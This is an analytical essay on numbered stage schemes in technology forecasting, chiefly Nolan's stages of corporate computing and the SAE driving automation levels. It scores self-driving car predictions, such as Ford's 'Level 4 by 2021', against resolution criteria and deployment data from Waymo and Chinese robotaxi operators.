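# Numbered stage schemes in technology forecasting and regulation: driving automation levels, readiness levels, Industry 4.0, Society 5.0 and AI levels

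## What is a numbered stage scheme, and what must be true for it to forecast anything?

A numbered stage scheme is a list of numbered stages or levels that people use to classify a technology, a product, an organisation or a society. Engineers sort driving systems into levels from 0 to 5. Funding agencies place inventions on a readiness scale from 1 to 9. Governments have announced a fourth industrial revolution and, in Japan, a fifth kind of society. AI companies have proposed numbered steps towards artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most of the mental work people do. People also use these numbers to make predictions, as when someone who learns that a car is at Level 2 asks when Level 4 will arrive.

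In August 2016, Ford announced that it would have a high-volume vehicle capable of "SAE level 4" in commercial operation, for ride sharing, in 2021. BMW Group, working with Intel and the vision-chip company Mobileye, also announced in 2016 that series production of highly automated cars would come in 2021. SAE is the engineering society whose standard J3016 defines the driving levels. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ford autonomous cars could be available to the public. Eventually* quoted a definition of Level 4 at the time, under which the system does all of the driving in a given mode even if a person fails to respond to its request to take over.

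Shortening Ford's plan to "Level 4 by 2021" leaves out most of what a customer or a city planner would want to know, including where the car would drive and whether anyone could buy one. Ford wrote on its web page that the car would run only within geo-fenced areas, which are bounded on a map, and its chief executive, Mark Fields, spoke of "a predefined area" in an interview that Fortune (2017) reported. Ride services would come first and sales to consumers later, according to Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*. The level also doesn't indicate the number of cars, the price of a ride or the crash rate.

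A different company, Waymo, was running a service that fits the description more than a year before the end of 2021. In October 2020 it opened its fully driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix, Arizona, within a service area that Carscoops reported as 50 square miles. "Level 4 by 2021" was therefore right if it meant part of one desert city, but it didn't help anyone who had planned to sell the family car.

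### What the numbers classify, and what people do with them

These schemes classify different things, so a 4 on one has no relation to a 4 on another. An SAE level classifies which parts of the driving the machine does and which the person does. A technology readiness level classifies evidence, so a device that would work may still rank low because nobody has tested it yet. "Industry 4.0" and "Society 5.0" are names for periods of history that people coined as those periods were beginning. Some AI scales rank what a system can do, some rank how much it does without a person's approval, and some mark the point at which an ability becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

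People use the numbers to describe a technology ("this shuttle is Level 4"), to forecast ("by 2021"), to set gates, and to assign responsibility. A gate is a rule that allows a project or product to proceed only once it has reached a given level. Assigning responsibility includes cases where a court or an insurer asks whether the person or the machine was driving. A scale can be good for one of these uses and poor for another. A description requires only that two competent people, given the same definitions, arrive at the same number. A gate works only if reaching the level is associated with whatever the rule-maker cares about, such as safety. People can assign responsibility only if they can tell which level applied at a particular moment, such as the second before a crash.

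In practice, stage schemes mix forecasting, advice and classification. *Maturity Models in Information Systems Research* (2011), a review of stage models for organisations, describes their stages as forming "an anticipated, desired, or logical path". An anticipated path is a forecast, a desired one is advice, and a logical one is a way of arranging cases. A manager who buys a stage model from a consultant may well not know which of these it is.

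### Order without distance

Nearly all of these schemes are ordinal scales, meaning that their numbers give an order but not distances, so adding or averaging them has no fixed meaning. Suppose engineers grade the parts of two satellites from 1 to 9 by how thoroughly tests have shown each part to work. The first satellite has four parts, all at 6. The second has parts at 8, 8, 6 and 2. Both average 6, but the second satellite's lowest-graded part is little more than an idea, and the satellite cannot fly until somebody makes that part work.

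The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. On an ordinal scale, any renumbering that keeps the order is as good as the original. Renaming levels 8 and 9 as 12 and 13 raises the second satellite's average to 8, well above the first's. Renaming levels 1 and 2 as −7 and −6 instead lowers it to 4, although the hardware is the same in both cases. The first satellite's weakest part is at level 6 and the second's is at level 2, and the first stays ahead under every such renumbering. It is therefore legitimate to compare the satellites by their weakest parts, but not by their averages.

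Real assessments have the same trouble. Mattia (2011), in *An Exploratory Study On Using Stage Theory To Develop A Data Management Measurement Framework*, graded 35 organisations on four kinds of data management, using a five-stage scale. Three organisations were at stage IV in managing the definition and quality of their data, and each of two other kinds had one organisation at stage V. No organisation was above stage III on the combined score.

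By 2017 BMW was speaking of "level 3.5" for its 2021 car. Autocar India (2017) explained this as a bridge between Level 3, where a person must still step in at times, and Level 4, where nobody needs to. The scheme doesn't define the distance between levels, so half a level has no clear meaning. BMW could have meant a car that is at Level 4 on motorways and Level 3 elsewhere, or a quite different car that is always at Level 3 but seldom needs a person to step in.

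### Scoring a forecast

Finding out whether a scale helps forecasters requires scoring their forecasts against a resolution criterion, which is a test, fixed in advance, that decides whether a forecast came true. "By the end of 2021, some company carries members of the public on public roads with nobody at the wheel" is a usable criterion, and Waymo met it. If the criterion also included Ford's word "high-volume", Waymo's service in Phoenix would no longer show whether it was met, because nobody had said how many vehicles make a high volume.

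Forecasters also need to state how sure they are. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Calibration describes a whole set of forecasts, so readers can learn little about it from one hit or miss, and nothing from a date given without a probability.

### The four stage assumptions

Someone might infer from the time cars took to go from Level 1 to Level 2 that they will need about twice as long to go from Level 2 to Level 4. This inference depends on four assumptions, each of which an observation could refute.

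| Assumption | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Stages come in order | A case shows the marks of a later stage before those of an earlier one, or slides back |
| None is skipped | A case arrives at a later stage without passing through the one before |
| One track captures progress | Measures that should rise together do not, so that one case is at several stages at once |
| Steps are of comparable size | One step takes many times as long, or costs many times as much, as the next |

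Ford itself planned to break the rule against skipping levels. Its technology chief explained in 2016 that the company would go for Level 4 instead of Level 3 (Electrek, 2016). Skipping a level invalidates a forecast that Level 4 will come only after Level 3 has spread, but the levels still work as descriptions, because a car can be Level 4 however its makers got there.

### An early test: Nolan's stages of corporate computing

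Long before driving automation had numbered levels, Richard Nolan of Harvard proposed a stage theory of how companies adopt computers that was definite enough for other people to check. He started in 1973 with three firms, talking to their managers and plotting their computing budgets over time. The budgets followed an S-shaped curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off.

King and Kraemer (1984) analysed Nolan's argument in *Evolution and organizational information systems*. Nolan treated the computing budget as a stand-in for many other things, including company strategy, management practice and the state of the technology. He treated the bends in the budget curve as the borders between stages, then read into each stage a typical way of planning, organising and controlling computer work. In Initiation, a firm brings in computers for basic needs and does little planning. In Contagion,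 use spreads and costs rise sharply until senior managers become alarmed. In Control, the firm introduces central departments, standards and charges to users, and these controls are often too strict. In Integration, the firm relaxes the controls sensibly and spending grows more slowly.

Nolan wrote in 1973 that no organisation had yet reached Integration, the last stage, but that some soon would, and that their costs would then grow more slowly. A year later he and Cyrus Gibson renamed the stage Maturity, reported that some organisations were already in it, and offered the model to managers as a guide to what was coming.

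Nolan acknowledged in 1979 that the slowdown had not come and that computing costs had kept growing fast. He attributed this to new technology and new knowledge, and extended the model to six stages, with Maturity now as the last. King and Kraemer objected that he had rewritten the premises to suit a changed conclusion. They also noticed that the new final stage had no resolution criterion. A firm would reach it when its set of computer applications was "complete", but Nolan did not specify how to recognise completion. He cited in support studies of 35 companies and a large number of IBM customers, but published no data from them.

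In 1977, Lucas and Sutton looked for the stages in the budgets of California local governments and found growth closer to a straight line than to an S. Nolan had derived the borders between his stages from an S-curve, so he had no basis for drawing them, at least for those governments. A better measure might still have revealed stages.

The assumption of a single track fared worst. Goldstein and McCririck (1981), in *The Stage Hypothesis and Data Administration*, surveyed 273 large Canadian organisations to test Nolan's expectation that more mature computing departments would be more likely to have a formal office for managing data, and did not find the link. They also found that the measures of maturity correlated too weakly with one another to be aspects of one common thing. If that is right, the stage number did not measure any single quantity. Strassmann (1976), in *Stages of growth*,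 had already described this situation from a practitioner's perspective, saying that a typical organisation might have its data processing at stage IV and its telecommunications and word processing at stage II.

Strassmann pointed out that a firm with no experience could "jump" stages simply by buying a sophisticated software package. Two decades later Kaye and Little (1999), in *Non-linear and Dysfunctional Development Path of Information and Communication Technology*, argued that late adopters in general enter near the top. They also doubted that the order is fixed, because a bad experience with a new system can send an organisation back to methods it had abandoned. King and Kraemer had already made a similar objection to the smooth curve after watching organisations swing back and forth on questions such as whether to centralise. These observations and arguments don't include counts of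 how many firms jumped stages or slid back, so they are weaker evidence than the Canadian survey.

There is less evidence about the size of the steps. Nolan did not claim that they were equal, but a manager who wanted to predict when the next stage would begin would have had to assume something similar. Kaye and Little note that the age of a firm's computing department did not correlate with its stage, so the number of years elapsed is a poor guide to which stage a firm has reached.

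King and Kraemer also had data from their own study of 56 cities in ten countries. They had not designed it to test Nolan's stages, but when they grouped the cities by stage, those with the most "mature" policies had the most trouble with their computers. Perhaps those cities had adopted the right policies but not yet made them work, or perhaps the belief that organisations gain control through learning was too hopeful. King and Kraemer acknowledged the objection that cities are not companies, but doubted that it explained the result.

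Some tests gave Nolan's theory partial support. Drury (1983), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Stages of DP Growth*, could not validate the full set of benchmarks for each stage but found that individual benchmarks were related to particular management issues. Mahmood and Becker (1985), in *Effect of Organizational Maturity on End-Users' Satisfaction with Information Systems*, found a significant relationship between Nolan's benchmarks and user satisfaction, though each benchmark was a weak predictor on its own. Seven empirical studies were available when Benbasat and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 1984, and together they put the theory in considerable doubt. According to Mattia, the early studies had each given only a partial view, some confirming the stages and some rejecting them, and nobody had found the right combination of benchmarks for maturity.

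The model stayed popular anyway. Watkins's *Analysing Stages of IT Development* lists half a dozen later schemes built on it and quotes four reasons Friedman gave in 1994 for its popularity. It was the only explicit model of how computing departments develop over time, academics could test it, managers could take advice from it, and it summarised what many organisations had been through. Friedman thought it had tested poorly because it was "underspecified" and left out other influences. This is a fair defence of the model as history, but it does little to defend it as a forecast, since a manager in 1979 would have had to know which other influences to add.

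King and Kraemer also praised the model. In an earlier version of their critique, *Evolution and Organizational Information Systems* (1983), they called it an "insightful organizing framework" and valued its account of how managers shift between tight control and deliberate slack. Strassmann recommended stages as a planning aid. A firm could compare its own cost curves with other firms' experience and ask, project by project, whether the next step would pay. He thought a firm would sometimes find that fairly rudimentary technology was good enough for another five or ten years.

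## What do the SAE levels of driving automation say?

An SAE level describes how a person and a machine divide the work of driving while a particular feature of the car is on. SAE wrote the levels to provide common words for who does what, because people used terms such as "self-driving" for very different machines. Unlike Nolan, SAE did not derive its levels from a growth curve.

### Where the six levels came from

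Numbered levels of automation date to 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank at MIT studied how people control undersea robots from a distance. Their ten levels ran from a person who makes every decision to a computer that decides and acts without consulting anyone. In between, the computer might suggest an action, or carry one out once the person approved. Canellas and Haga, in *Unsafe At Any Level*, credit Sheridan with the idea and report his much later remark that he never intended levels as "a prescription for designing automation".

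Government scales for cars came decades later. In 2012 an expert group at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) described five degrees of automation in a study of the legal consequences of automating driving. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published its own five levels, numbered 0 to 4, in 2013. SAE issued J3016 in January 2014. The SAE task force largely adopted the German degrees and added a sixth, Level 5, for a system that can drive wherever a person reasonably could.

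SAE revised the document in 2016, 2018 and April 2021, the last time jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024), the first version settled technical terms, and later ones also covered the roles of people, the running of fleets and the centres that help driverless cars remotely. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the entry for *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* in the catalogue of DIN, the German standards institute. In September 2026 the 2021 ISO/SAE edition of the *Taxonomy* was still in use, and the British standards catalogue listed it as current but under review.

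### Deriving the levels

The level definitions depend on three terms. The first, the dynamic driving task, is the moment-to-moment work of driving. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), it includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users. It excludes choosing a destination or a departure time, so automatic route planning doesn't raise a car's level.

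A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it to work in. One feature's domain might be motorways in slow traffic and fair weather, while another's might be a single military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour.

Fallback is the response when something fails or the car is about to leave its domain. A person may take over the driving. Otherwise, the person or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights flashing.

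Most of the scale then follows from three questions:

1. Who steers and controls speed? If the driver does both, the feature is at Level 0. If the system does one of them, it is at Level 1. If the system does both, it is at Level 2 or above.
2. Who watches the road and responds to what is there? If the driver does, the feature stays at Level 2. If the system does, it is at Level 3 or above.
3. Who handles failure? If the system sometimes relies on a person to do so, the feature is at Level 3. If the system can always do it alone, it is at Level 4 or 5.

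The scale uses driving conditions only to distinguish Level 4 from Level 5. A Level 4 feature works within a limited domain, while a Level 5 feature can drive anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled driver could.

| Level and SAE name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
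| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person on standby, who becomes the driver | Limited |
| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A feature counts toward a car's SAE level only if it does part of the driving on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car with nothing else is at Level 0. A car with ordinary cruise control is also at Level 0, because the system holds a speed without reacting to the traffic ahead. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, is at Level 1.

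An SAE level describes a feature rather than a whole car. SAE International gives the example of one vehicle with adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a highway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. When the driver turns all of them off, the car is at Level 0. "A Level 3 car" is therefore shorthand for a car that has a Level 3 feature, which the owner may use for only a small part of their driving.

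### One traffic-jam feature at three levels

Suppose a carmaker sells a feature for motorway traffic jams. In a jam, it steers, brakes, accelerates, and detects and reacts to cars cutting in. When the jam clears, or the car comes to a crash scene the feature can't get round, it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over and keeps driving for several seconds while they do.

The system steers and controls speed, so the feature is at Level 2 or above. It is above Level 2 because the system also watches the road and responds, and below Level 4 because the person handles the fallback. The feature is therefore at Level 3, where the person may look away from the road but must be ready to respond to a request to take over.

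The same feature would be at Level 2 if its maker knew that it missed some hazards, such as a load that has fallen off a lorry, and told the driver to watch the road throughout. The two versions would drive identically in an uneventful jam. People can easily misjudge this boundary. General Motors' Super Cruise, for example, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but is at Level 2. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained in a 2021 interview with SAE International's magazine editors that this is because the driver has to keep watching, as Super Cruise may give no warning when something goes wrong.

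The original feature would be Level 4 if its fallback alone were changed so that the system could bring the car to a minimal risk condition by itself whenever necessary, even if the person didn't respond. The person could then sleep. The car could still sound an alert when the jam clears, but safety would no longer depend on anyone responding to it.

To count as Level 4, the system must be able to do this every time. A system that can pull over onto an empty hard shoulder, but not on a bridge without one, is still Level 3. So is a system that only stops in its lane after the person ignores a request to take over. SAE International calls such a stop "failure mitigation", not fallback. A Level 4 system may also stop in its lane as its fallback, so an onlooker can't tell the level from the manoeuvre.

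Extending the original feature to work at full motorway speed, in rain and in the dark would leave it at Level 3, although this might well be the hardest of these changes to engineer.

The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 can also depend on what a remote operator does. Suppose a double-parked van blocks a driverless taxi. A person in a control centre could steer the taxi round the van with a joystick, or send it instructions and let the system drive. Wendling put the remotely steered taxi at Level 3 and the instructed one at Level 4, though pedestrians would see no difference between them.

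### No specification, ranking or required sequence

SAE International says that J3016 "is not a specification and imposes no requirements." A feature can fail to meet the definition of Level 4 without being "non-compliant" or "unsafe".

The standard also describes its levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal". The numbers are names and don't indicate "relative merit, technology sophistication, or order of deployment". The standard also rules out fractional levels, giving 2.5 and 4.7 as examples of incorrect usage. Wendling likewise said that there are no levels in between, and suppliers who advertise "Level 2-Plus" are breaking this rule.

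Calling the levels "nominal" goes too far, however, because the system takes over more of the driving as the levels rise from 0 to 5. SAE refers to a "step-wise progression through the levels" in its account of how it adapted the German degrees. It is fairer to say that the levels rank features by how much of the driving the system does, not by how good they are, how hard they are to build or when they will arrive.

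Driverless people movers on enclosed tracks, such as airport shuttles, have existed for decades, and SAE International classes them as Level 4. They are comparatively easy to engineer because barriers keep everyone else out. A Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads needs far more capable technology. The standard's own example therefore contradicts the first two stage assumptions, that stages come in order and that none is skipped.

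The assumption of a single track fails for a related reason. The levels combine who does the driving with where the system can do it (its domain). The standard describes these as independent but merges them into one list "for simplicity". To describe a feature accurately, a company has to state both its level and its domain. Newspaper headlines and company announcements usually give only the level.

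### The maker assigns the level

Levels are "assigned, rather than measured". According to SAE International, nobody can specify a set of tests that would conclusively establish a feature's level. The level reflects what the maker designed the feature to do and what the maker expects of the user. Somebody could use the traffic-jam feature every day for a month without learning whether its maker designed it to respond when a load falls off a lorry or expects the driver to do so.

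Poor performance therefore doesn't automatically change the level. A feature designed for Level 5 remains at Level 5 after it encounters a road it can't handle. A person who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still, by definition, its "fallback-ready user". A prototype designed for Level 4 is at Level 4 even while a test driver watches the road and intervenes to prevent crashes, because the level describes the product the company hopes to sell. The test driver is doing much the same job as the driver of a Level 2 car, with the same risks of boredom and late reactions.

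Without this rule, a single failure could lower the level, so the number would change from week to week and drivers would not know what the maker expected of them. The drawback is that the level depends largely on what the maker claims. Wendling thought that a company that claimed Level 3 for a Level 2 feature would expose itself to serious liability and to complaints from competitors. Those pressures discourage makers from claiming too high a level, but do much less to stop them from claiming too low a level, which can be an advantage where higher levels face stricter rules. The rule also complicates forecasting, because a prediction that "a Level 4 car" will be on the road by some year could come true through a prototype with a test driver in it, unless the resolution criterion excludes such prototypes.

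### The handover at Level 3

Level 3 has attracted the most technical criticism. The person may stop watching the road but must take over in time when the system asks. The standard requires the system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request but sets no exact figure. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels 333 metres in ten seconds. In that time, someone who was reading has to look up, understand the traffic and begin to drive.

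If the person doesn't respond and the system then disengages, nobody is driving. Inagaki and Sheridan (the Sheridan of the 1978 levels) examined this gap in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (2018). They worked out an optimal design for the request to intervene, and proved that a Level 3 system with that design does not fit under the single label "conditional driving automation". They concluded that the definition is incomplete and the list lacks at least one important level. They thought SAE could solve the problem by adding a level or rewriting the definition of Level 3.

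SAE kept six levels in the 2021 edition. Wendling answered that a Level 3 system can't sensibly hand over in an emergency, so it has to deal with anything urgent itself before passing the driving to the person. She said Germany had already put this principle into law. If makers follow it, the gap becomes much less dangerous, since the person takes over a car that is already out of immediate trouble.

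The standard's examples are less reassuring. In one, a front tyre bursts while a Level 3 system is driving in stop-and-go traffic. The person feels the car pull sharply to the left and intervenes to move it onto the shoulder. The plan for this urgent failure therefore relies on someone who was allowed not to watch the road. The standard also mentions that a car may stop in its lane if nobody responds, but the definition of Level 3 doesn't require this. Inagaki and Sheridan still have a point, because two cars with the same Level 3 label can do different things when the person doesn't respond.

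### Teamwork, and whom the levels serve

Canellas and Haga, who study how people interact with automation in aviation and military operations, object to dividing driving between a machine and a person. They compare Level 2 to a two-person assignment in which only your teammate has the instructions. You know that your teammate may stop without notice, that you will then have to finish the job immediately, and that any failure will be entirely your fault.

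They call this "leftover allocation", in which engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the person. In a Level 2 car, the driver is left mostly to watch, and researchers have known since the 1950s that people can't watch attentively for long. The driver has too little to do until something goes wrong, and then has far too much. Drivers who seldom drive manually also lose skill over time. Canellas and Haga conclude that crashes in Level 2 cars were foreseeable, and they hold regulators as well as manufacturers responsible for allowing the design.

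SAE's defence is that J3016 classifies designs and doesn't recommend any. In the standard, a role is the part somebody is meant to play under the design, whether or not they do. J3016 also mentions user monitoring as a safeguard, mainly at Levels 2 and 3, and other SAE committees write guidance on it. Wendling said in 2021 that every Level 2 system on the road had some form of driver monitoring. She also described how Tesla drivers had got around theirs by hanging a weight on the steering wheel.

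This defence works for the document but not for every use of it. When a regulator adopts the levels as its own categories, as NHTSA did, people can start to mistake a definition that includes "the driver supervises" for evidence that drivers do supervise. The research that Canellas and Haga cite suggests that many won't do so for long.

Another objection is that the levels are more useful to engineers than to city councils. They show which parts of the driving the system performs, but not which streets the vehicles can use, in what weather, who will benefit, or whether the council must repaint the lanes or keep cyclists away. Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the pods that run on their own track at London's Heathrow Airport have both been labelled Level 4, although they have little in common. The rising numbers also suggest that more automation is always progress and that Level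 5 is the eventual endpoint. That suggestion favours companies raising money for automated cars over towns that might be better off with slow shuttles in a bus lane.

SAE largely agrees with the first half of this complaint, since it asks for the domain to be stated alongside the level. But it deliberately gives less detail about domains than about roles, because there are so many possible domains, and this leaves the part that matters most to a city the least developed. On the wider complaint, Wendling called J3016 "a convention" that "could be other than it is", and added that its critics could not make their argument without its vocabulary. She also described it as an engineering standard that was "not really aimed at the general public". That is hard to reconcile with the document's guiding principles, one of which is to be "useful across disciplines, including engineering, law, media,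 and public discourse".

### What drivers understand, and simpler schemes

SAE publishes a simplified chart of the levels for the public, but its designers never found a way to depict the task of watching and responding to the road, which separates Level 2 from Level 3. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, argued for replacing the levels in public discussion with a few modes based on the driver's job. PAVE's *Safe Autonomy*, a short introduction to his proposal, attributes much of the public confusion to the levels describing the car from an engineer's point of view instead of the driver's.

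In *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues from MIT's AgeLab and the testing organisation Consumer Reports tested whether better wording would reduce confusion about the levels. In July 2018, 292 people completed their online surveys. Of these, 111 saw SAE's names and definitions, in language such as "sustained and operational design domain-specific execution". The other 181 saw plainer definitions that the team had written, under one of three sets of names.

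For each of six types of automation, respondents ticked the tasks they would still have to do themselves: brake and accelerate, steer, monitor the environment, and respond in an emergency. They could also tick "none of these". They scored a point for each of the four tasks they correctly ticked or left blank. They averaged 2.77 out of 4, compared with an expected 2 for guessing at random on each task.

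The plainer wording did better on two of the six types, worse on two and not significantly differently on the other two. Its worst result was for a car that drives itself only in certain conditions, such as on highways. Under the best of the three names, "Conditional Self-Driving", respondents averaged 1.62, which is below the coin-tosser's score and significantly below the score for SAE's Level 4 wording. The definition may be part of the reason. It describes technology that does all of the driving in limited conditions, and a sensible reader might tick some tasks because they would have to drive everywhere else.

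The comparison also favoured the new wording, because for each type the researchers compared their best-scoring name with SAE's only one. A mixed result despite that advantage counts against the idea that clearer names are enough. The survey is limited evidence about car buyers in general, since the respondents came through notices and university websites and their average age was over 60. It also tested how well people read a definition, not how they behave in a car.

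Respondents did best at the extremes, where either the person or the machine does nearly everything. Seppelt and colleagues therefore suggested telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". This would clear up the most dangerous misunderstanding, because anyone using a Level 2 feature would know that they are driving. The two labels would help less with Level 3, where people ride until the car signals them to take over. The team's six types included a test vehicle with a professional at the wheel instead of a Level 3 feature for ordinary owners.

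## Did the driving levels help anyone forecast self-driving cars?

The levels helped forecasters distinguish a driverless taxi that works in some places (Level 4) from a car that can drive itself anywhere (Level 5), and people who made that distinction expected Level 5 much later. Otherwise the levels helped little. Companies that named a level missed their dates as regularly as companies that didn't, and the technology did not arrive in the order of the numbers.

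### What the forecasters expected

Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues, in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, reviewed forecasts of automated passenger cars for the United States or the world. They searched four research databases up to September 2022, read 633 articles in full and found a timeline in 100 of them. Most of the 100 repeated someone else's date, so the team traced the citations back to the original forecasts and ended up with 67 timelines from 43 sources. The earliest appeared in a 1967 issue of Popular Science.

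Some forecasters gave a range of years, and the team treated the first year as the optimistic forecast. The table shows how soon people would be able to use or buy a vehicle at each level, according to these optimistic forecasts.

| SAE level | Number of forecasts | Mean wait (years) | Shortest and longest wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6.0 | 4 and 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 4.3 | 0 and 9 |
| 4 or 5 | 9 | 5.2 | 0 and 12 |
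| 5 | 8 | 14.9 | 8 and 28 |

In the first two rows, forecasters put Level 4 closer than Level 3, which is odd if you think of the levels as a ladder. This is partly because the forecasts were made in different years. But neither Underwood nor Mersky assumed that the steps between levels were of similar length. Underwood's 2014 forecast had Level 3 arriving in 2018, Level 4 in 2019 and Level 5 in 2030, so he kept the order but made the last step eleven times as long as the one before. Mersky, writing in 2021, put Levels 3 and 4 in the same year, 2030.

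The best evidence that the levels were useful is that forecasters expected Level 5 about ten years later than Level 4. Those who grouped the two as "Level 4 or 5" predicted waits close to those for Level 4 alone. A reader who took such a forecast to mean a car that could drive anywhere would have expected it about a decade earlier than forecasters who treated Level 5 separately.

These samples are very small, though, with three to nine forecasts in each row. The shortest and longest waits for Level 5 both come from Litman, who in 2022 gave the dates 2030 and 2050. Many writers also used "autonomous" or "driverless" without defining them, so where a source gave no SAE level, Agrawal and colleagues inferred one from the context. A wrong inference would put a forecast in the wrong row, which could noticeably change the averages.

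The review's main finding is that no timeline for mass deployment, whether from a company, a government body or a researcher, had been met by September 2022. This is plainly right about mass deployment but too harsh on some of the forecasts of availability, defined in the review as the point when consumers could "use or purchase" the vehicles. Townsend, for example, forecast in 2014 that Level 4 taxis would be commercially available in 2020, and Waymo's public service in Phoenix opened in October 2020. Townsend's forecast, as listed in the review, seems to have required no more than that.

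### The company promises, scored again

The team also gathered 36 predictions that companies and their executives had made in the press since 2012. Because the search was not exhaustive, the sample may favour promises that made headlines. The median prediction was that private cars would be ready in 4.5 years and taxis or delivery services in 3.5, compared with 6 years in the research literature. Agrawal and colleagues marked 23 of the 36 as unrealised.

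Only 12 of the 36 predictions named an SAE level. Nine of those 12 are marked as failed, and the other three had later deadlines. Of the 24 predictions without a level, 14 are marked as failed. In both groups, nearly every prediction whose deadline had passed had failed, so naming a level did not make a promise noticeably more reliable, though it did make some promises easier to check. When Mercedes-Benz said in 2018 that certain models would have Level 3 in 2020, anyone could see two years later that they didn't.

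The review's marks can be disputed. Ford predicted in 2015 that self-driving vehicles would be available in pre-defined areas by 2020, though not necessarily from Ford. Waymo's service in Phoenix fits that description, and the review lists it among the events of 2020, yet it marks Ford's prediction as unrealised. The team probably did this because it had classed the prediction under private vehicles, and Waymo's vehicles weren't for sale.

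Eight more predictions have fallen due since the review closed.

| Prediction, with the year it was made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intel: driverless cars commercially available (2012) | 2022 | Missed for private cars |
| Motional: taxi service with Lyft in major US cities (2020) | 2023 | Missed; the service ran in Las Vegas, with safety drivers |
| Pony.ai: automotive-grade production of a fleet (2021) | 2023 | About two years late |
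| Aurora: self-driving taxis on the road (2019) | 2024 | True, but because of other companies |
| Continental: automated cars available for motorways (2016) | 2025 | True only of Level 3 features in a few expensive cars |
| Nissan: driverless cars commercially available (2016) | 2025 | Missed |
| Honda: "production-ready" Level 4 cars (2017) | 2025 | Missed, if production-ready means that buyers can order one |
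| Renault-Nissan and Microsoft: driverless taxis available (2017) | 2025 | True of Waymo, not of Renault-Nissan |

In total, five predictions missed and three came true on a generous reading. Aurora's requires the most generous reading of the three. The review counts a taxi with a safety driver as self-driving, and companies were already running such taxis when Aurora's chief executive made his prediction, so it was arguably already true.

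Four predictions remain open. Hyundai, General Motors and Uber have until 2030, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has until 2042. None of these deadlines had passed by September 2022, so the review's finding that every prediction failed covers only forecasters who named an earlier date. General Motors has since closed Cruise, the subsidiary whose technology it had hoped to put into personal cars.

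### "Level 4 by 2021" under three tests

Ford's promise of a Level 4 vehicle in 2021 shows how much the score of a forecast can depend on its resolution criterion. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 had given an 80% chance to the statement "there will be Level 4 vehicles in the United States by the end of 2021". Level 4 doesn't specify the size of the operational design domain, so at least three tests would have been compatible with the statement.

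1. **A Level 4 vehicle carries passengers on one closed route.** This was true before anyone made the forecast, thanks to airport shuttles.
2. **A company carries the general public in one city with nobody at the wheel.** Waymo's service in Phoenix met this test.
3. **A private buyer anywhere in the country can order a Level 4 car.** This was false at the end of 2021, and was still false four years later.

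The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who says 50% to everything gets 0.25. Under the first two tests the forecaster scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Under the third, the same belief about the same events scores (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64.

Only the second and third tests were worth forecasting in 2016, since the answer to the first was already known. A sensible forecaster would have given those two very different probabilities. Ford never launched the high-volume ride service it had promised. In October 2022 it gave up on Argo AI, the company developing its driving system, and took a loss of $2.7 billion.

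### Level 4 taxis came before Level 3 cars

Private cars with a Level 3 feature reached the public after Waymo's taxis did. Honda leased out 100 cars with a Level 3 traffic-jam feature in Japan from March 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling one in Germany in May 2022, at first for motorway traffic below 60 kilometres an hour, and BMW followed in 2024, three years later than it had announced. The feature has stayed rare. Mercedes left it out of the updated S-Class in early 2026 and concentrated on a Level 2 system that works on many more roads. A carmaker bears much more responsibility when something goes wrong at Level 3, which is one reason to stay at Level 2.

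Level 4 taxis have meanwhile become a real but still small business. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 US cities by the end of October 2026 (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In California alone, it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, according to an analysis of state data (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

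The Chinese operators have fleets of roughly similar size. Pony AI reported 2,768 robotaxis in its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to *小马智行* (2026), an article about Pony AI on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October. But Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) pointed out that these cities are at different stages. Baidu is only testing in some, carries passengers in others, and in others carries them with nobody in the driver's seat. The number of cities can therefore obscure as much about the service as an automation level does.

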